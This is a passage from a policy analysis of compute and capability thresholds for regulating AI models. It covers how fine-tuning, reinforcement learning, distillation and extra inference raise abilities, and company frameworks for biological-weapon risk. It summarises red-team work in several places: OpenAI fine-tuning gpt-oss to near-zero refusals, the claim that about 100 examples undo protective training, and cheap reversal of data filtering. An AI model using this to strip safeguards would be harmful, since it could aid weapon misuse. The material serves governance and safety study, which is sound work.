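Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, which it trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula, the training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A second company downloads the model, trains it further and keeps the new weights private. The table shows what happens if the further training uses 50 billion, 6 trillion or 8 trillion tokens. The last row applies the Diffusion Rule as BIS wrote it in January 2025.

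| | 50 billion tokens | 6 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations added | 3 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the original compute | 0.25 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| EU: does the second company become a provider? | No | No | Yes |
| California: is the result a frontier model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: is the second company a frontier developer? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
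| Diffusion Rule: licence needed to export the new weights? | No | Unclear | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The middle case is unclear because of the words "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The entry has two notes numbered 2. If the 25 percent is measured against the compute of the original model, the allowance is 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the second company has exceeded it. If it is measured against the original and new training combined, the allowance is 4 × 10²⁵ and the company is within it. On the second reading, the American and European tests are the same, since a modification equal to a third of the original makes up a quarter of the combined total.

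If the first company had kept its weights private and licensed them to the second, all three versions would have needed an export licence under the Diffusion Rule, unless an exception applied. The European and Californian results would not change.

Several companies could also train a model further in turn. If each of three companies added 30 percent to the compute of the model it received, and treated that model as the original, the total compute would more than double (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2) without any of them becoming a provider in the EU.

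A much smaller change may matter more, since about 100 examples are enough to undo a model's protective training. If each example is 1,000 tokens long, a single pass through them takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on this model, or one two-hundred-millionth of the original compute. That is far too little to trigger any of the modification rules. Governments could not fix this by lowering the allowance, because a limit low enough to cover those 100 examples would also cover nearly every hospital, bank and student that fine-tunes a model.

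### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using compute despite these weaknesses. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more harmful. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a regulator can check it against data-centre records. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler want governments to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely, and to base developers' obligations on tests of the models themselves.

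The case for a training-compute threshold is strong on certainty and ease of checking. A developer that has kept its records can calculate 6 × N × D in a minute, whereas a test for dangerous abilities can take weeks, and people may still dispute how hard the testers tried.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Developers get more out of the same compute with cleaner data, better training methods and tools such as web search. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, overtook within a year. By the formula, training the Llama model took about 7 × 10²³ operations (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), less than a fifth of the roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon (180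 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens).

Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also reject compute as a measure of danger by itself, but they differ from Hooker over how much risk a compute threshold may miss when used as a filter. If a model below the threshold gets no further attention, its developer may never run the tests that would show that the threshold wrongly excluded it.

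The size of the problem depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated, from models built between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate has continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.4 × 10²⁵, a seventh as many. The uncertainty range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so after those 23 months the developer could need anywhere from a third to a twenty-fourth of the original compute.

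*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured the effect of individual improvements by removing them from small models. Earlier estimates put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but the improvements tested, together with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency has therefore probably improved fastest for the largest developers, who are above the thresholds anyway, and more slowly for someone training a small model. That makes a fixed threshold somewhat safer than the eight-month figure suggests. But both studies measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall at a different rate.

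There are also reasons both to raise and to lower compute thresholds, whereas the old limits on computer speed only ever had to rise. As budgets grow, more models exceed a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted over 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. But training is also becoming more efficient, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No single number can follow both trends, so a legislature has to choose between reviewing ever more models and letting more capable ones go unexamined.

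A training-compute threshold is also harder to enforce than a limit on chip performance, which an inspector can still measure years after the sale. An investigator who finds a file of weights on a foreign server can count the parameters, but the file does not record how many tokens the developer trained on, whose model the developer started from, or how much training came later. The investigator needs the developer's records for those facts, and a company that has secretly fine-tuned a stolen model is unlikely to have kept any.

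## How fine-tuning changes what a model can do

Rules that count added compute are based on the assumption that a little more training does little to change what a model can do. Experiments since 2023 contradict this assumption for some abilities and support it for others, depending on the kind of change made to the model.

Suppose a hospital's model answers questions about a rare disease badly. It may lack the facts, have them but reason poorly, or need a search engine, or its developer may have trained it to decline medical questions. Each fault has its own remedy, and a definition of a controlled model has to account for all of them.

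| Change | What happens | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge or skill | Training adds something that the weights did not hold | The original model fails even after many attempts |
| Ability brought out | Training turns a rare success into a common one | The original model succeeds now and then |
| Refusals removed | The model answers questions it used to decline | Scores rise only where the original declined to answer |
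| Better use of the same weights | Users add tools or let the model reason for longer | The file of weights is identical |

In practice one project often makes several of these changes at once, and its final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What small additions were worth in 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such changes on a common scale by asking how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations scores as well after the change as an unchanged model trained with C′ would, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ ÷ C.

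One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about a thousandth of the compute of Toolformer's original training.

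| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1 percent | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01 percent | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the question | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
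| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05 percent | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10 percent | Unchanged |

Even the one of these that uses the most compute, at 10 percent, is well below the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines. Two of them involve no training, so no threshold based on training compute could cover them.

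The estimates of these gains are rough, and each applies only to particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. The 20-fold gain from giving a model a calculator does not apply to every task. When OpenAI fine-tuned a model to follow instructions, the gain was over 3,900 on following instructions and nothing on many other language tests. Anyone using such figures in a rule has to ask which ability the rule is about.

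### A thousand worked examples

By 2025 researchers were greatly improving models' performance in mathematics with tiny amounts of data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They chose 1,000 of these examples and fine-tuned the Qwen model on them for 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

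The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AIME is an American contest for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. For the last column, the researchers kept the new weights and made the model keep reasoning when it was about to stop.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
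| MATH500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

The one-third line is measured in operations, so the seven hours must be converted. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) uses a conversion rate equivalent to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour, which puts seven hours at about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Alibaba trained the original model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D formula. The fine-tuning added roughly 0.0002 percent to the original training compute, and it would have had to be more than 100,000 times larger to reach a third of it.

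The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3 percent on AIME, hardly better than training on the chosen thousand. A thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7 percent, and a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7 percent, the same as before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the random and the chosen examples is four problems, but the chosen examples also gave better scores on the other tests.

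Nearly half of the Gemini answers in the chosen set were wrong, so s1 can't have improved mainly by memorising correct solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was "already present" after the original training on trillions of tokens, and that fine-tuning merely activated it.

### Reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero by rewarding good answers instead of supplying them. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each one was correct and in the required format, and training made the better answers more likely.

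The strength of the push depends on how an answer compares with the other 15. DeepSeek subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

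During training, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when researchers took the most common of many answers to each question. Training also made its answers much longer, so part of the gain came from using more computation on each question.

DeepSeek then built the finished R1 from the same base with several more rounds of training. The whole project took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, and cost about $294,000 at rental prices. At the same conversion rate, that is about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 5 percent of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used to train the base model. Even if the chips had run at their full theoretical 16-bit speed, the share would have been about 16 percent. If another company had made R1 from DeepSeek's published weights, it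 would not have become a provider under the EU guidelines, even though R1 was one of the best reasoning models in the world at the time.

The improvement was uneven. The table compares R1 with the ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 |
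| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 |

A program can check a contest answer almost instantly. Checking a software repair takes much longer, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Factual recall improved only slightly, which makes sense if the training brought out reasoning but added few facts. Someone who wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach a model a dangerous laboratory skill would first need a quick and reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

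DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models to pass on R1's skill, using about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning written by an earlier version of R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6 percent on AIME. The examples average about 5,400 tokens and DeepSeek used each two or three times, so the fine-tuning took at most about 0.07 percent of the compute originally used to train the Qwen model. Muennighoff and colleagues had fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800 times fewer examples, and their model scored 56.7 percent on AIME.

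### Was the ability there already?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. It compared reinforcement-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any one of k attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models solved more with many attempts. The trained models' lines of reasoning were ones the base models could already produce. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base models and is limited by them.

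Whether fine-tuning seems to give a model a new skill can depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. Training that raises the success rate from 1 to 80 percent looks like a new skill when the model gets one attempt, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts only from about 92 to nearly 100 percent.

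The finding fits the way DeepSeek's method works, since a question that the model never answers correctly gives no training signal. But the bound may not be firm. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a planned sequence of problems can carry a model beyond its base. Training on easy problems could plausibly let the model occasionally solve slightly harder ones, and those successes could then be rewarded. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

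For controls on dangerous abilities, the difference between adding a new skill and bringing out an existing one depends on how easily a user can check the model's answers. A hacker can run 256 candidate programs and keep the one that works. A person following laboratory instructions may need weeks and scarce materials for each attempt, so a model would be nearly useless to them if it were right once in a hundred times, but not if it were right four times in five.

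### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to further train a near-final version of the model in biology and cybersecurity.

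Refusals were easy to remove. The released model declined nearly all unsafe requests in one of the biology tests, but further training reduced its refusal rate on unsafe requests to near 0 percent. Its general science scores held up. On that biology test, which asks for long written answers, the released version scored 0 because it refused, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. A tester who took the zero as a measure of the model's knowledge would have badly underestimated it.

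Further gains in biology were more modest. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights were not public, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models were about equal on average.

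The extra training did almost nothing for the model's cybersecurity skills. The researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. In five simulated computer networks, no version of the model completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from a lack of general competence, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time, which had already been a major target of the model's earlier training.

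OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the level OpenAI calls High. A model at that level could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

This is the best evidence that fine-tuning has limits, since few attackers could match OpenAI's methods, but it covers only one model from 2025. The researchers say they may have fallen short of the true maximum because their training data was small and patchy, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of their data, and warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues.

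The experiment would also have been hard to detect with a compute rule. At the $4 per H100-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a seven-figure budget buys between about 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a range entirely below the EU's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ for modified high-impact models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already in the weights, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8 to 9 percent of the training documents. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they did no better than chance on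 one form of a test of the removed biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. Filtering held up far longer than safeguards added after training, most of which earlier studies had undone within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still lacked the material after fine-tuning on harmless text about other subjects, but the same fine-tuning quickly broke safeguards added after training. A company that adapts a model for its own business can therefore remove those safeguards by accident.

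OpenAI had tried a milder version, cutting several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut, and found no clear difference in biology. Halving the data on a subject evidently reduces a model's ability in it far less than removing nearly all of the data.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) confirms that filtering training data makes a model more ignorant and shows that the ignorance is easy to repair. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, from the training data of models of various sizes, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered ones trained with 7,000 times less compute, and filtering had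 a larger effect on larger models.

That figure measures how little a model knows at release, not the cost of teaching it the rest. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured that cost for protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance at every size and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The researchers also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and knew how to use it.

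*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by adjusting the weights at every fiftieth step of the original training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model of about a billion parameters level with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. Resistance increased with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the text of 15 to 20 books.

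| Added training | Share of the original compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s1, seven chip-hours | 0.0002 percent | AIME score rises from 26.7 to 50.0 |
| *DETER*, 2.09 million tokens | 0.01 percent | Suppressed medical knowledge returns |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens | 0.06 percent | Filtered model still resists |
| R1's examples to a Qwen model | Up to 0.07 percent | AIME score reaches 72.6 |
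| Protein model, 12 to 20 chip-hours | 0.25 to 0.4 percent | Lost performance on viral proteins returns |
| DeepSeek-R1, 147,000 chip-hours | 5 percent | Contest mathematics far above the chat version |
| EU line for a new provider | 33 percent | |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and tests differ. But all of them are far below the threshold, including the case where the training failed, so a regulator can infer little about a modification's effect from its size.

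The filtering experiments also have weaknesses. The models are small by current standards, and answering multiple-choice questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. Researchers also disagree about what happens as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training to recover one of the lost abilities, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models. If that share keeps rising with size, filtering may protect a large model better than these results suggest.

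All of these repairs required the missing data. Anyone can download that data for medicine or common viruses, but it may not exist for a skill that only a few specialists have and have never written down. In that case, the cost of the chips does not matter.

### Unchanged weights with more to spend

A user can sometimes give a model missing knowledge without training it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The models did well because they could read and apply information they had never learned. Some safeguards added after training prevented this, but every defence failed once an attacker combined fine-tuning with such passages. As the researchers note, somebody who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model may add little. It would add more if the user had to combine hundreds of technical papers.

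Longer reasoning is another way to get more out of the same file. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on each of four sets of tasks. Every system did better with each increase in its budget. The study measured these gains on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. Running ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger batch beats the best of the smaller one with odds of ten to one. Letting the agents work ten times longer eventually gained less than that, so beyond a certain point users would have done better to start several fresh sessions.

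The benefit of the extra spending varies widely by task and model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results with and without a limit of $0.80 per challenge on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking challenges. Without the limit, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18.8 percentage points more of the challenges and DeepSeek v4 Flash 10.3 points more. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because most of the challenges it could solve cost less than $0.80. On a set of defensive tasks, where agents had to investigate an intrusion, the extra money often paid only for more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial clue.

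*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar spread. Scores on some tests, including FrontierMath, which covers very hard mathematics, kept rising well beyond the budgets that evaluators usually publish, while scores on others rose only slightly. Factual recall seems to improve least. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after evaluating 14 models with different amounts of reasoning, as one would expect, since thinking for longer can't recover a fact that was never stored in the model's weights.

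A test with a small budget may therefore show accurately what an ordinary user could get from a model but greatly underestimate what a government could get by spending a thousand times as much. A rule that defined a controlled model by its score would also have to state the test's budget and tools.

### What a finding at release can cover

A government might examine a model when it is released and decide whether it is controlled. How long that finding stays true depends on what changes later and on who holds the weights.

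| Later change | Published weights | Weights kept on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | Officials can allow for it by judging the model as if it had none | The company can add outside filters and close accounts |
| Ability brought out | Testing at release reveals part of it | The company decides who may fine-tune, and can test again |
| New knowledge or skill | Depends on data that others may add | The company can screen training data, but users can still paste in documents |
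| Tools and longer reasoning | Covered only up to the tools and budget tested | The company can limit reasoning time and the tools it provides, but not what users do with the answers |

Refusals are the easiest case. Officials could disregard an open-weight model's refusals, as the missile regime disregards operating restrictions on range. OpenAI's experiment shows that disregarding refusals is practical and can completely change the result. Officials could reasonably give some credit to the safeguards on a model that runs on a company's servers, as long as the company maintains them and nobody steals the weights.

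Hidden ability is harder to account for, because testers have to find it first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and established methods cannot give high confidence about the true limit. A finding that a model is dangerous is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is safe.

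Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures would start at a level of ability below the one considered hazardous. The experiments show that its width would be hard to choose. Seven chip-hours of fine-tuning nearly doubled a score in contest mathematics, while OpenAI's best efforts barely raised a score in hacking. A buffer wide enough for the gain in mathematics would catch many models that no amount of fine-tuning could make into capable hackers. Regulators would need a separate buffer for each dangerous ability and would have to revise each one as methods improved.

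When fine-tuning adds new knowledge, a finding that the original model is controlled could extend to every derivative, as the Diffusion Rule's did for private models above its limit. That would cover a version taught virology, but also one that a hospital had taught to read X-rays. If the original was not controlled, each later version would need its own finding, and if the weights were published, officials may never learn that those versions exist.

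A company that keeps its model's weights private can at least repeat the tests whenever it updates the model or adds a tool, so the finding can be revised after release. But others can still pass on some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. s1 was made by fine-tuning an Alibaba model on a thousand answers that Gemini had given through Google's ordinary programming interface. Because s1 contains none of Gemini's weights, a definition that traced models by their weights would record it only as a descendant of Alibaba's model.

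## Capability thresholds and how they are tested

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so in principle it can cover changes that a compute threshold misses. If fine-tuning makes a model more dangerous, its score on the right test should rise, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used. But someone has to devise that test and run it well. So far the largest AI developers have written the most detailed thresholds, for their own use, and the EU has put a looser version into law.

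### From a feared harm to a decision

Developers have paid particular attention to the risk that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, shows how a developer can set a capability threshold for that risk.

OpenAI first defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then asks what abilities in a model would make such harm more likely. A novice who wants to make a pathogen may fail because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that textbooks don't explain, so a model that could give the help an experienced colleague would give would be dangerous. OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background who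 want to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a substitute. OpenAI uses questions written by specialists about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Some cover how to fix failed laboratory procedures. Before testing, OpenAI chooses a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold.

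The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most the model can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using its highest settings and the best tools available. If the company plans to publish the weights, it also fine-tunes the model, as it did with gpt-oss.

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions about failed experiments, specialists answer 40 percent correctly, and the company sets a warning line at 30 percent to leave a safety margin.

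| Version tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model as released, which refuses many questions | 12 percent |
| Same model with refusals removed | 27 percent |
| Refusals removed, with web search and more time to reason | 34 percent |

Testers who stopped at the second version would clear the model. The third version scores above the warning line but below the specialists. With 200 questions, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200), or about 6.6 percentage points either way, so the model's true ability could be below the warning line or level with the specialists.

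At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top management decides. A model that reaches High must have safeguards against misuse before its release. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment", so in Kaplow's terms it is closer to a standard than to a rule, even though it is partly based on numerical scores.

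### Three companies' thresholds for biology

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) serve the same purpose as OpenAI's framework. Each company has a lower and a higher threshold for biological weapons.

| Company and date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with, for example, a science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | A well-funded team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
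| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself make a biological threat from start to finish with the right equipment |
| Google, April 2026 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | The model helps the same people enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

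Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds differ from their lower ones in both the user's skill and the novelty of the weapon, whereas Google's two thresholds differ only in the amount of harm. A model that was useless to beginners but could help a leading laboratory design a new pathogen might therefore cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds without crossing either of Google's.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising with each competitor's release, which would make every new model seem to add little.

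Competitors' models can affect what a company does once its own model has crossed a threshold. Google considers whether similarly capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. If they are, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly and stays stricter than the competitor. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic used to present some measures as its own commitments and now only recommends them to the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its existing protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

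OpenAI has a second set of thresholds for legal purposes, in a separate document announced in May 2026 on how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The harms that the *Frontier Governance Framework* aims to avoid include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far less than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's own policy. But the two thresholds for biological weapons are worded almost identically in both documents. How much harm a company wants to prevent seems to have little effect on where it sets its thresholds.

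### When a changed model needs another test

Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar work. The current policy has no numerical rule for retesting. Anthropic now publishes a new analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It also reports on the risks of all its released models every three to six months.

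After each round of further training, Google checks a model's origin, size and scores on general tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI also considers how people will use the model. Releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding a major feature can each require a new assessment, even if the weights are unchanged. An update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in ability can also require one. But if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, it normally assumes that a fine-tuned version needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think that version has become much more capable.

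Suppose a developer fine-tunes a released model on laboratory manuals, and its score on failed experiments doubles while its general scores stay the same. Anthropic might not have to publish a new analysis if it had already analysed a stronger model. Google might find the gain if it ran a short version of its biology tests, which its framework allows but doesn't require. OpenAI's rule would cover the gain, but only if somebody noticed it.

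Under all three policies, staff need some idea of what a changed model can do before they decide whether to test it fully. That is reasonable for a company that constantly updates its models, since fully assessing every version would be wasteful. But general scores are a poor guide to what a model can do after narrow fine-tuning, which someone who wanted a dangerous model would be likely to use. The policies also don't require outsiders who download and change the weights to test anything.

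### What the EU means by "high-impact capabilities"

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also presumes that a model has them based on its training compute, but only as a proxy for this comparison.

This definition needs no amendment as models improve, but a model that was among the best in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026, even though it can help a novice with a pathogen just as much as before. The compute presumption partly makes up for this, since the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't change when better models appear.

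The European Commission can use its power to designate models below the compute threshold either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, which include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on tests of ability, including how well the model learns new tasks, how independently it works and which tools it can use
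- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end users

Suppose a company distils a small model from a much larger one, using 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the compute threshold. The small model does nearly as well as the best models on difficult tests, so the Commission could designate it for its capabilities. It could also designate a less capable model because of its reach, since the Act covers models with an equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

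The Act also lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model for this purpose. This is stronger than anything in the companies' policies, because the developer can't lawfully refuse. The Act requires developers of high-impact models to test them and reduce the risks, but it sets no passing score for biology or any other danger, so it leaves much of the detail to policies like OpenAI's.

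### Findings in 2026

In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, for weapons that are not novel. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

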